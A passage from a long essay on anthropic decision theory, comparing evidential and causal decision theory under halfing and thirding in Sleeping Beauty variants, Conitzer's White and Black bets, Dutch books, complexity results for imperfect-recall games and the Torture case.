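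A halfer who follows EDT repeats this calculation when she wakes, and declines. A thirder who follows EDT accepts, because she counts the second awakening in both the probability and the payoff, and so expects to gain 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33. A CDT agent leaves the second awakening out of the payoff, so she counts it only if she uses the thirder's probabilities.

| Method | Value of accepting | Largest loss she would risk on Heads |
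|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | −$0.50 | $2 |
| EDT with halving | −$0.50 | $2 |
| CDT with thirding | −$0.33 | $2 |
| EDT with thirding | +$0.33 | $4 |
| CDT with halving | −$1.00 | $1 |

Briggs proves that the second and third methods protect Beauty from Dutch books by comparing her with an imaginary agent who bets only once in each possible world, with the stakes multiplied by the number of times Beauty can expect to wake there. An earlier theorem by Paul Teller shows that this agent is safe from Dutch books if she updates by ordinary conditional probability, and any Dutch book against Beauty could be turned into one against the imaginary agent. The proof assumes that Beauty chooses the same way at awakenings she cannot tell apart, that her choice tells her nothing about the coin, and that a bet has no effects beyond its payoff.

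The pairing makes someone's opinion about a coin depend on her theory of choice, which may seem odd. Briggs gives a second argument for it, based on accuracy instead of money. The Brier score penalizes a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, so if Beauty's credence in Heads is p, her penalty is (1 − p)² on Heads and p² on Tails. If she adds up the penalties from all her awakenings, she expects a total of ½(1 − p)² + ½ × 2p², which is lowest when p is 1/3. If she averages the penalties within each possible world, she expects ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is lowest when p is 1/2.

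Briggs thinks that a CDT agent should minimize her total inaccuracy, because being accurate at one awakening does not cause her to be accurate at another. Briggs thinks that an EDT agent should minimize the average instead. For her, accuracy now is evidence of equal accuracy at the other awakenings, so a total would reward her for giving too much credence to worlds in which she wakes often. But "too much" here has to mean more than a halfer would give. A thirder who follows EDT can answer that the total rewards the right credence, so this argument is unlikely to persuade her. Briggs admits that the approach mixes practical with theoretical rationality, but replies that nearly every argument for having probabilistic beliefs does too.

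### Evidence that should not matter

Briggs also found a weakness in halving. In Technicolor Beauty, a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, a friend rolls a die and leaves a piece of coloured paper where Beauty will see it. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, the colours are reversed. The four combinations of coin and odd or even roll were equally likely on Sunday. Red paper rules out "Heads and even", in which she would have woken only once and seen blue. A halfer who sees red and rescales the other three probabilities now gives Heads a probability of 1/3, although the colour seems to tell her nothing about the coin. A thirder already gave Heads 1/3 and does not change her mind.

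Beauty can even do this to herself. Briggs credits Robert Stalnaker with the observation that she could toss a coin several times whenever she wakes. On Tails she has two chances to see any particular sequence of results, so a halfer who sees it becomes more confident of Tails. After n tosses, her probability for Heads is 1/(3 − 2⁻ⁿ). The table applies this to the $1 and $3 bet, for an EDT agent who is sure that she would make the same choice whatever the tosses showed. (The formula and the figures are not Briggs's.)

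| Tosses on waking | Halfer's probability of Heads | EDT value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | −$0.50 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4/11 | +$0.18 |
| 10 | just over 1/3 | +$0.33 |

Two tosses are enough to make the halfer accept a losing bet unrelated to the tosses. Briggs counted the instability of halving against EDT, but did not make this point about betting. If EDT agents must be halfers and halving is unstable, that is a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to prefer CDT.

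### General rules for forgetful players

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer extended both pairings to any single-player game in which the player forgets things. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* sets out the two rules for assigning probabilities. Let I be an information set, a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart.

Generalised thirding: Pr(she is at decision point h | I) = Pr(h) / expected number of visits to I

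Generalised double halving: Pr(the course of the game is z | I) = Pr(z) / Pr(she visits I at least once)

The second formula applies to every course of the game that passes through I, and every other course has probability zero. Beauty expects to wake 1.5 times, so generalised thirding gives each possible awakening a probability of (1/2) / 1.5 = 1/3. She is certain to wake at least once, so generalised double halving leaves the probability of Heads at 1/2.

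The halving is "double" because Beauty still gives Heads a probability of 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. David Lewis, another kind of halfer, thought that the probability should then rise to 2/3. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed that this exposes Beauty to a Dutch book even if she follows EDT. For example, she could take a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on Tails and loses 15 on Heads, and then, after learning that it is Monday, a bet that wins 10 on Heads and loses 20 on Tails. Both bets look fair to a halfer of Lewis's kind, but together they lose 5 either way. Following EDT doesn't prevent the loss, because she is offered the second bet only once and so has no choice at another awakening to consider.

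An EDT agent who uses generalised double halving ranks changes to her plan at one information set as she would have ranked them ex ante. Her choice there can't affect her chance of getting there or the games that never pass through it, so the interim value of a changed plan is its ex ante value minus one constant, divided by another. She therefore has no reason to depart from the best plan at any single information set. Oesterheld and Conitzer also showed that any plan that satisfies her would satisfy a CDT agent who uses generalised thirding.

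The reverse does not hold. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a small game as a counterexample. The player may pass through information set A twice before she reaches information set B. At A she chooses Left with probability l, Right with probability r, and otherwise a third option that earns nothing. At B she chooses X with probability x and otherwise Y. Her expected payoff is 5lrx + r(1 − x).

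Suppose she plans to take the third option at A and X at B, which earns nothing. CDT permits this plan, because the prize of 5 requires one Left and one Right, and changing a single choice can't provide both. EDT rejects it, because she could randomize evenly between Left and Right on both visits. But EDT permits her to choose Right at A and Y at B, which earns 1. The best plan is to randomize evenly at A and choose X at B, which earns 5/4, but to switch to it she would have to change what she does at both information sets.

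Finding the best plan can be very hard. Even in games with one information set and at most three moves, deciding whether any plan reaches a given ex ante value is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Plans that merely satisfy CDT or EDT are easier to find. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects the results for one player. In the table, fine precision means the permitted error can be exponentially small relative to the size of the game, and rough precision means it is only polynomially small.

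| What the player looks for | Fine precision | Rough precision |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that reaches a given ex ante value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A plan that satisfies EDT with double halving | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| A plan that satisfies CDT with thirding | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that one can solve, perhaps very slowly, by making repeated small improvements. The improvements are discrete steps in PLS and continuous adjustments in CLS, which lies inside PLS and is probably smaller. Some of the upper bounds need extra assumptions. For instance, those for EDT require a fixed limit on the number of options at each information set. With several players, a combination of plans that satisfies EDT may not exist.

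A forgetful player can therefore find a plan that roughly satisfies EDT in reasonable time, but the plan may be poor. Deciding whether any such plan reaches a given ex ante value is again NP-hard.

### White, black and grey rooms

These guarantees cover one information set at a time and hold the player's behaviour at the others fixed. Conitzer derived the story of White and Black from his original case, which he designed to show what happens when choices in different information sets are correlated.

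Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember waking before. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. Nobody offers her a bet in the grey room.

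| Monday's room, then Tuesday's | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bets on waking | −24 | +9 + 9 | +9 + 9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In a white room, Beauty can rule out only "black, grey", and halfers and thirders both give each of the other three sequences a probability of 1/3. If she follows EDT and expects to make the same choice in white and black rooms, her calculation is the same as White's, so she values accepting at 4, although the policy's ex ante value is −3. Halving can't correct this, because it discounts only awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart, and she never wakes in a white room twice.

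Conitzer considers one way for a halfer to escape, using Nick Bostrom's theory of self-locating belief. In this theory, a reference class is a group of observers or awakenings from which a person treats her own as a random draw. Suppose Beauty's class contains awakenings in white and black rooms but not grey ones. A random draw from the class is certain to be a white room if the sequence is "white, grey", but has only a 1/2 chance of being one if the sequence is "white, black" or "black, white". The three sequences then have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so she gives "white, grey" a probability of 1/2. She values accepting at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 and declines.

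Conitzer objects that leaving out the grey room is hard to justify without mentioning the bets, and that it is hard to believe Beauty's credences should depend on which bets she will face.

### Two conditions for halving to work

Halving is a general repair for an EDT agent only if the agents (or the awakenings of one agent) make the same choice exactly when they have the same information, and only if each cares equally about all of them.

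The green rooms meet both conditions and the marbles do not. A copy who wakes in a green room has the same information as every other copy in one. Some copy was bound to see green whatever the digit of pi was, so under generalised double halving she keeps heads at 1/2. She values saying yes at −$20, as she did beforehand, and says no. But Alice, who has drawn a green marble, knows that she is Alice, so even a halfer must give the mostly green bucket 90%. Bob's evidence concerns his own marble, so he and Alice have different information, yet each still expects the other to give the same answer. Alice therefore says yes. This is a weak repair for EDT because the two problems have the same payoffs and the same $20 loss, yet its success depends on whether the people involved know their own names.

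The first condition can also fail when people have the same information but do not choose alike. In the case of the ten people who may be wearing red jackets, someone who still gives Heads a probability of 1/2 takes the losing deal if she thinks the others are only weakly likely to choose as she does.

An example shows why the agents must care about each other. Every copy in a green room guesses how the digit came out, winning $10 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. A halfer who cares about all the copies reasons that guessing heads will either win $10 for 18 of them or lose $10 for 2 of them. She values the guess at 1/2 × $180 − 1/2 × $20 = +$80, so she guesses heads. A halfer who cares only about her own winnings values the guess at zero and has no reason to prefer heads to tails, even though copies who guess heads in green rooms are right nine times out of ten.

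### Identifying with everyone who chooses alike

Oesterheld has suggested, as a possible answer to Conitzer, that an agent should, roughly, identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with her. This wider notion of who she might be would remove the distinction between the copies and the people with marbles. The idea comes from an earlier essay by Oesterheld, which Treutlein (2017) linked to in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*.

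White would then treat Black's situation as one she might be in herself. When she wakes, she learns only that somebody who chooses as she does is awake, and she was already certain of that on Sunday. Seeing a white room doesn't change her probability for "both awake" either, because a person picked at random from those awake sees white with probability 1/2 whether one agent is awake or both are. That probability therefore stays at 1/2. EDT values accepting at 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50, so she declines.

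The proposal also gives a reason to leave out the grey room, since Beauty makes no choice there that could be correlated with her choice in the white room. Oesterheld developed the idea while working on how an agent with a description of the whole physical world should identify which parts of it might be her, and he has said that his motive was unrelated to Conitzer's example.

Conitzer's complaint about credences that depend on bets still applies. If everybody with a green marble must answer, Alice identifies with all of them, and her credence that the bucket is mostly green stays at 50%. If the experimenter asks only Alice, she has nobody else to identify with and her credence rises to 90%, even though she has drawn the same marble in the same way. Under the rule that Cooper and colleagues devised for CDT, an agent's credence about where she is also depends on how sharply other people's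 policies respond to hers.

Someone might reply that Alice's 50% is only a weight for choosing, not her opinion about the bucket. This is coherent but hard to distinguish from updateless EDT, in which an agent also chooses by her prior probabilities even when her evidence supports different ones.

Requiring perfect correlation causes another difficulty. If White is certain that Black will match her choice, she identifies with Black and declines. If she is only 99% sure, the correlation is no longer perfect, so she does not identify with Black. Her probability for "both awake" returns to 2/3, and she again expects to gain about 33 cents by accepting. A tiny doubt about whether Black will match her should not turn a bet worth −50 cents into one worth +33 cents. One could let her identify with people in proportion to how closely they match her, but she would then need a rule for turning degrees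 of correlation into probabilities about who she is.

### Dividing responsibility

Bostrom suggested a repair that leaves the agents' beliefs unchanged. If several people make a decision together, each takes responsibility for only her share of the result. White still assigns probability 2/3 to "both awake", but she credits herself with only half of the $2 that she and Black would win.

Value of accepting = 2/3 × $2/2 − 1/3 × $3/1 = −$0.33

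In the green rooms, 18 copies share the gain of $12 and 2 copies share the loss of $52.

Value of saying yes = 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2.00

Both verdicts are now right because two factors cancel in the general formula. Updating multiplies the weight of each state by the number of deciders, K, and sharing the responsibility divides the payoff by K.

Value with shared responsibility = Σ P(w) × K(w) × V(w)/K(w) / Σ P(w) × K(w) = ex ante value / average number of deciders

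Dividing the ex ante values by the average number of deciders, which is 1.5 for White and Black and 10 for the green rooms, turns −$0.50 into −$0.33 and −$20 into −$2. The marbles also give −$2, because the result requires only that White or Alice count everyone whose choice is correlated with hers, whether or not the deciders have the same information.

When the agents bet separately, each agent's share of the total is the result of her own bet, so she reaches the same answer as CDT. When they share a bet, she does better than a CDT agent can be sure of doing, because she still supposes that the others will answer as she does. For example, twins who together gain 10 if both go left and 4 if both go right each compare 5 with 2 and go left.

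An agent who divides the credit must not also be a halfer. Suppose Beauty can take a bet at each awakening that wins $1 on Tails and loses $1.50 on Heads. Before the coin is tossed, always accepting has an expected value of +$0.25. A halfer who takes half the credit for the $2 on Tails values accepting at 1/2 × $1 − 1/2 × $1.50 = −$0.25. She turns down a good bet because neither her credence nor her share of the winnings reflects the extra awakening on Tails.

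The best independent reason for dividing credit comes from bookkeeping. The two agents with sensors kept private records that showed a gain while their shared account lost $300, because each recorded their full joint earnings. If each had recorded half, each record would have shown a loss of $150, and the two would have added up to the actual loss. Anyone who pays several people for a joint result has to divide the credit in some similar way to avoid paying for it more than once.

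But White wants to know how much the account will gain if she accepts, and if both agents are awake it will gain $2, not $1. Under EDT, an agent should maximize expected utility, and White's utility depends on the balance of the account, not on her contribution to it. Dividing the credit is especially awkward in the paperclip version of the green rooms, because an agent who only wants there to be more paperclips, and doesn't care who makes them, has no reason to count herself responsible for an eighteenth of one.

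The number of sharers can also be unclear. In the green rooms, one refusal is enough to stop the payment, so a copy who refuses could claim credit for the whole difference rather than an eighteenth of it. If White thinks Black is only fairly likely to match her, the rule leaves open whether she counts as one of two deciders or the only one. An agent could settle such questions by choosing the divisor that restores the ex ante value, but she would have to calculate that value first.

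## Is accepting the bet a mistake?

White's bet counts against EDT only if three claims are true:

- White's choice is evidence of Black's, although the two have seen different things.
- White is right to give "both awake" a probability of 2/3.
- If a policy loses money on average by the prior probabilities, an agent who carries out her part of it chooses irrationally.

Since White has evidence about Black and gives "both awake" a probability of 2/3, EDT recommends that she accept the $1 and $3 bet. On Sunday, the policy of accepting had an expected value of −$0.50. If it is irrational to follow a policy that loses money on average, EDT's recommendation is wrong. A defender of EDT can argue either that it does not recommend the bet, or that it does and White should accept.

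### What White learns from her own choice

The best-known argument that an agent's act tells her nothing new is the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells devised in the early 1980s. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain it, the prediction in Newcomb's problem and the agent's choice both come from her beliefs and desires. If she can feel these inclining her towards a choice before she acts (the "tickle"), her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. She then has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

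Suppose White notices on waking that she is inclined to accept. Black, if awake, has the same inclination. If White already knows this, she may learn nothing more about Black from her act, and she can compare her options with Black's choice held fixed. Her own bet is worth −$0.33, so she declines, as a CDT agent would. But selfish twins who reason this way defect against each other. Anyone who likes EDT because it recommends cooperating with a twin and taking one box in Newcomb's problem therefore cannot use this argument, known as the tickle defence, to keep White from accepting.

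The defence also fails if White is certain that Black, when awake, will match her. Let t be everything White knows about her own beliefs, desires and inclinations. As long as t leaves both acts possible,

Pr(Black accepts | t, White accepts) = 1

Pr(Black accepts | t, White declines) = 0

If White is certain of something, she stays certain of it whatever else she learns. Learning about herself could break the link only if she learned which act she will perform, and then she would have nothing left to decide.

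Conitzer remarks that 99% confidence in a match is enough, and for this bet the threshold is only 75%. But EDT's recommendation also depends on why the twins sometimes fail to match. Suppose they always wake with the same inclination, and each independently acts against it by accident one time in 200. They match about 99% of the time. Yet once White knows her inclination, she gives Black a 99.5% chance of following it whether or not she follows it herself. Her act is therefore no longer evidence about Black's, and she declines. Suppose instead that the colour of the room has no effect on their reasoning in 99 cases out of 100, and in the other case leads them to opposite choices. White can then learn something about Black's choice from her own act that she could not learn from her inclination, and EDT still recommends the bet.

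So the 99% has to be White's confidence after she has taken account of everything she knows about her own mind. She can meet this condition even if she knows exactly what she wants and believes, because she may not yet have worked out what to do. Two people who start the same long division know the same numbers, but the first to finish still learns what the other will get. Similarly, if White has to reason her way to a decision, she learns something new about Black when she reaches it.

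Some decision theorists add a requirement that changes EDT's advice without denying the correlation. They call an act ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is sure she will perform it. If White is sure she will accept, she is also sure that Black will accept if awake. She therefore expects 67 cents from declining and 33 cents from accepting, so accepting is not ratifiable, but declining is. Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of this requirement because it sometimes rules out every act. The requirement also doesn't help when White and Black share a single bet that needs both their consent, because a White who is sure that both will accept expects 33 cents from accepting and nothing from declining.

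Conitzer also considers a more limited version of EDT, which applies only when an act is evidence about the environment, such as a brain lesion or a predictor's decision, and not about similar choices by oneself or others. He doubts that anyone can state this restriction coherently. For example, a predictor may work by simulating the agent, in which case evidence about the prediction is also evidence about someone who reasons as she does.

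### Should White change her beliefs?

An agent could avoid the loss by giving "both awake" a probability other than 2/3, as some of the proposed repairs require. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects this approach. If halving suits EDT agents and thirding suits CDT agents, someone who is unsure which theory is right must adjust the probability she gives to the outcome of a coin flip to fit her views about decision theory. That probability would also have to depend on how much she cares about other people.

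Let a be the weight White gives to a dollar of Black's relative to one of her own. If EDT is to approve exactly the bets that make money ex ante, White's probability for "both awake" must be 2/(3 + a). (This formula is not DiGiovanni's.) It gives 2/3 if she is selfish, 4/7 if she values Black's dollar at half her own, and 1/2 if they share everything. Her probability that Black is awake would therefore depend on how much she values Black's winnings.

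DiGiovanni can think of no other subject in which beliefs should depend on values in this way. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was surprised that people adjust their beliefs in order to bet a certain way when they could simply bet that way. Paul Christiano, who would give up updating, replies in effect that the arguments for updating were about betting in the first place. DiGiovanni responds with the example of a person who makes only one decision in her life. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her and she has no long run to consider, but it still seems to matter how likely she thinks things are. He also sees no good reason to choose a prior for its simplicity and then judge an updating rule only by its effect on bets.

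DiGiovanni seems right about this. If White could bet on whether Black was awake with only her own money at stake, she would need to use the 2/3 probability to bet well. Conitzer also accepts the 2/3, so he and DiGiovanni disagree only about what the loss, as calculated from Sunday's perspective, proves.

One reader of DiGiovanni's essay compared updating EDT to a faulty recipe for purple paint. Adding the red either before or after the blue makes purple, but adding it both times does not. Likewise, the reader argued, an agent can count her extra awakenings in her beliefs or in her winnings, but not in both. DiGiovanni answered that a rule for belief and a rule for choice do different jobs. The comparison describes the arithmetic well, but it assumes that the agent aims to do what was best ex ante, which DiGiovanni denies.

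### Committing in advance

DiGiovanni builds his defence on the fact that EDT ranks only the acts available to an agent. Suppose that White and Black can sign a binding agreement on Sunday. They have no private evidence yet, so under EDT they should bind themselves to refuse Monday's bet, and the agreement is worth up to 50 cents to the account. If nobody offers them an agreement, each agent who wakes on Monday has evidence and no obligation, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday. On Sunday the possibility that only Black would wake counted against the bet, but once White wakes, she knows that it didn't happen. Similarly, in the counterfactual mugging, he thinks you should commit to paying if you can do so beforehand, but keep your money if you first meet the mugger after the coin has landed.

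An obvious objection is that White can hardly believe her probability of 2/3 if she would have promised on Sunday never to act on it. DiGiovanni replies that EDT does not require an act to be better than alternatives the agent has made unavailable. The reply is reasonable, since people often keep promises they would not make again.

However, the remedy is fragile. In a hypothetical sequel, White and Black have signed the agreement, and on Monday the bookmaker offers to release each of them from it for 10 cents. White expects Black, if awake, to buy a release too.

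Value of buying a release = 2/3 × ($2 − $0.20) − 1/3 × ($3 + $0.10) = +$0.17

They would therefore pay on Sunday to enter a binding agreement and pay again on Monday to get out of it. If they foresaw this, they would not pay for the agreement. So DiGiovanni's remedy works only if neither agent can buy her way out of the agreement.

Another reader pointed out that an agent who expects her later self to update would, if she could, rewrite herself to stop updating. Most future agents would then descend from ones who had made this change, and it would be strange if hardly anyone used the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni answered that, unlike those agents, he had not been bound by a predecessor. The reader then asked why, when he decides to stop updating, he should not act as if he had resolved to do so at fifteen. DiGiovanni replied that not acting this way might be a mistake by the standards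 of some earlier self, but not by his own.

He finds a precedent in Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", which applies the demands of rationality to a person at a single moment and does not require her to be consistent with her earlier selves. But White's loss does not depend on the bets being placed at different times. Suppose the account has a third owner, who spends Monday awake in an office and learns nothing about the two rooms. When White accepts, this partner values the policy at −$0.50. A bookmaker could then sell the partner the Sunday bet, and the account would be certain to lose 20 or 40 cents on bets that its owners had all placed at the same time.

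DiGiovanni could answer that White knows more than the partner does. White knows that she herself is awake, but the partner already knew that somebody would be. White's evidence, like a green marble, would help her in a private bet, but it does not help a group that bets no matter which member has such evidence.

### A husband and wife with one account

David Christensen argued in 1991 that people who share their money can lose money for certain without being irrational. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, quote his example, the double-agent Dutch book. A husband thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookmaker offers each of them a bet that he or she considers fair.

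| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's bet | −$3 | +$1 |
| Wife's bet | +$2 | −$2 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

Christensen thinks a couple can disagree about the weather without being irrational, so he concludes that a sure loss does not prove that two sets of probabilities ought to agree. He extends this conclusion to Dutch books spread over time. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller 2022) explains that replacing a person's later self with a second person turns a Dutch book against one person over time into a Dutch book against two people. If Christensen is right, White and Black's certain loss may prove little.

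Darrell Rowbottom objected that he and his wife discuss an investment before they make it, and that a couple who kept losing money this way would surely be irrational. Easwaran and Stern take a middle position. They hold that the members of a group should make their probabilities fit together to the extent that they share a goal and can coordinate. Two congressmen from the same party are at fault if they stake its popularity on opposite movements of the stock market, so that it loses a point in the polls either way. A congressman and a billionaire donor are not at fault if the law forbids them to discuss strategy. Nor are two mathematicians in 1965, one in Berkeley and one in Leningrad, who each have half the solution to a famous problem but can't talk because of the Cold War.

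On Monday, White and Black are like the two mathematicians, but on Sunday they could talk as freely as the congressmen. Easwaran and Stern acknowledge that "could have coordinated" is ambiguous in such cases. Someone who drank too much last night can't coordinate this morning with a self he doesn't remember, though he could have prevented the problem by drinking less.

White and Black don't need to communicate to avoid the loss, however. Two CDT agents in the same rooms would decline the separate bets without communicating. Christensen's couple lose their dollar because neither knows about the other's bet, and if they talked, both would see that the pair of bets is sure to lose. White and Black accept even though they have the same prior, know all the terms, and can each work out on Sunday what the other will do on Monday. In this respect their case is worse than the couple's, and Bovens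 and Rabinowicz said the same of the players in hats.

White also bets differently from the husband, who takes a bet that is fair at his own odds. At White's probability of 2/3, a fair bet that won $1 would lose $2, but hers loses $3. Her probabilities already fit with Black's, so Christensen's defence of people whose probabilities differ does not apply to her. Any fault lies in how she gets from her probabilities to a bet. Miller traces such losses to what computer scientists call Byzantine failures, in which a process produces an arbitrary value and nothing corrects it. This diagnosis doesn't fit White either, because she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

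### Accounting errors

Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* (2026), is sympathetic to EDT but calls losses of this kind "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". He points out that they occur in mundane situations, with no unfair predictor and no change in anyone's values. He also thinks they probably expose EDT agents to Dutch books that CDT agents avoid. If so, the problem is more serious than missing some gains that a commitment would have brought.

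One reader replied that accepting the bet in Christiano's calculator case is correct for an EDT agent. In the reader's variation, a single agent has a 99% reliable calculator, which shows that X is true. If the calculator is right, there is a 99% chance that someone will make N copies of her. If it is wrong, the chance is 1%. She should then bet on X at odds of 99 × 99 to 1, because X is probably true and, if it is, there will probably be many of her to collect the winnings. The reader suggested that this looks like double counting only because the two numbers are equal. Nobody would object to odds of 9 × 4 = 36 to 1 if the calculator were 90% reliable and the chance of copying were 80% after a correct reading and 20% after a wrong one.

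The ex ante calculation shows where the comparison fails. Suppose the bet wins $1 or loses L dollars, the prior probability of X is 1/2, and N is large. Before the agent in the variation reads her calculator, a policy of accepting is worth

1/2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × N × $1 − 1/2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × N × L

This is positive for any L below $36, which is also her limit after the reading. In Christiano's case, the limit is $99 beforehand and $9,801 afterwards. The agent in the variation is right to count both the reading and the number of copies, because they are separate matters of chance. The agent in Christiano's case counts a single fact, the reliability of the calculators, twice.

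Finnveden doesn't know how to stop making the error. The obvious cure is to choose by one's prior and never change it, but he has no complete and coherent prior, and he feels surer of his beliefs than of any prior behind them. Another participant in the discussion suggested a solution, using the example of two mathematicians who share an account and have each proved a different theorem. If each can treat the other as reasoning the same way, neither theorem can be essential to that reasoning, since each mathematician reasons without the other's theorem. The beliefs an agent needs in order to start reasoning would then be shared by both and would not produce the double counting. Finnveden found this plausible but not very robust.

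### A lottery ticket and a thousand copies

Finnveden also offers a harder test for those who would accept White's bet. An agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. She can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. She can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she chooses.

The ticket is worth $1, so she should donate the $10. But she considers a "buy and copy" plan, in which she buys the ticket and, if it wins, makes 1,000 copies whose experience is exactly like hers at this moment. Under this plan, 1,001 people will at some time be in her present state of mind if she wins, but only one if she loses. A thirder weights each result by the number of people in her position.

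Pr(win | buy and copy) = 0.01 × 1,001 / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01/11 = 91%

She therefore values the plan at about $91 under EDT and buys the ticket. The charity can expect $1 instead of $10. With only ten copies instead of 1,000, the ticket would look worth exactly its price to her.

White's acceptance changes the balance of the account, and increases it if Black is awake, whereas copying changes nothing the agent cares about and only makes winning look more likely to someone in her position. DiGiovanni's advice about commitment can't protect her either. An earlier self could rule out the plan in its present form, but would be attracted to a similar plan whose copies shared that earlier self's state of mind. Whenever she commits, she can plan to copy herself as she is at that moment.

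The test does not affect everyone who would take White's bet. An agent who uses generalised double halving keeps the chance of winning at 1%, values the plan at $1 and makes the donation. She still agrees with White about the 2/3.

A participant in the 2026 discussion blamed the result on "managing the news" under EDT rather than on updating. Managing the news means choosing an act because it would be good news to learn that one had done it. He suggested considering a theory like FDT that still updates. Such a theory might recommend refusing the ticket, but it wouldn't help White, because if she updates and then sets one output for both rooms, she still values accepting at +$0.33.

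### Paying to spoil a signal

Isaacs and Levinstein's Torture case also involves an agent who pays for good news. John will be tortured if a coin has landed tails. He sees two flashes, each of which is usually red if the coin has landed tails, and whenever he sees red he may pay $1 to make any later flash red as well. The table shows what happens in 200 runs that match the probabilities exactly.

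| | Red flashes in 100 runs with tails | Red flashes in 100 runs with heads | Share of red flashes that mean torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| John always pays on red | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

The kidnappers torture him in 100 of the 200 runs whether he pays or not. Paying costs him $218 over the 200 runs and only adds red flashes. Many of the added flashes occur in runs where he is safe, so each flash is less alarming.

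Isaacs and Levinstein concede that their first version of the argument depends on a disputed view about self-locating belief. Under the rival "Relevance Limiting Thesis", learning about one's own place in the world should not change one's opinion of what the world is like. John then learns from his red flash only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he pays, the probability of this is 0.59, and the probability that he sees red at least once and faces torture is 0.495. His probability of torture is therefore 0.495/0.59, or about 84%, in both cases, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

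They fix the case by adding a second coin, which makes one flash bright and the other dim. John never has the same experience twice, so the thesis no longer makes a difference. When he sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is 0.45/0.5 = 90% if he doesn't pay and 0.4725/0.545 = 86.7% if he does. There are two flashes whatever he does, so the main theories of self-locating belief all give these figures. Under EDT, he should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him.

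Isaacs and Levinstein mention a variant for readers who regard memory loss as a failure of rationality. In it, John has a twin, and both are sure that they will choose alike. Isaacs and Levinstein don't work out this variant, but suppose the coin decides the fate of both twins, and each sees one flash without knowing whose came first. A twin who sees red can pay to make any later flash red. His probability of torture is again 90% if he doesn't pay and 86.7% if he does, although he knows who he is and has forgotten nothing.

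Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence cannot help here, because whether John actually pays matters, not how inclined he feels to pay. They also turn a favourite argument for EDT against it. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box can ask those who take both why they aren't rich. In the Torture case, people who refuse to pay are tortured no more often than those who pay, and they keep their money. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer. A biotech company warns her the day before each attack, and she could pay it to add false warnings. Even under EDT, she would have no reason to pay for false warnings in future. But on a day when she received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had paid in the past, and John pays now to get the same kind of reassurance.

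DiGiovanni finds such behaviour counterintuitive but doesn't think it raises a new kind of problem for EDT. He compares it to the smoker's gene case and to the case of the homeowner who receives a letter about termites. If the predictor who sent the letter is perfect and the homeowner refuses to pay, she will turn out to have termites. He is willing to accept EDT's advice in such cases, and adds that an EDT agent could have committed beforehand to refusing. John could do the same before the first flash, since the payments would then look like a pure cost.

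Isaacs and Levinstein write that John "obviously shouldn't pay". In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that a strong feeling about what to do in a case is not itself a reason to do it. The feeling can help us find a reason, but we must then judge that reason on its merits. Here the reason might be that one should not manage the news, which means choosing an act just because it is evidence of something good. DiGiovanni warns that cooperating with a twin because he is certain to do the same also sounds like managing the news. Someone who rejects John's payment for this reason therefore has to explain why cooperation is different.

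We can object to White's choice without relying on such a feeling. She wants the account to grow, and by her own prior probabilities the policy shrinks it, even though the account gains over the runs in which she wakes. If she were betting only for herself, she could reasonably ignore the runs in which she stayed asleep, because she would have no money at stake in them. But the account is shared, so losses in those runs come out of it too.
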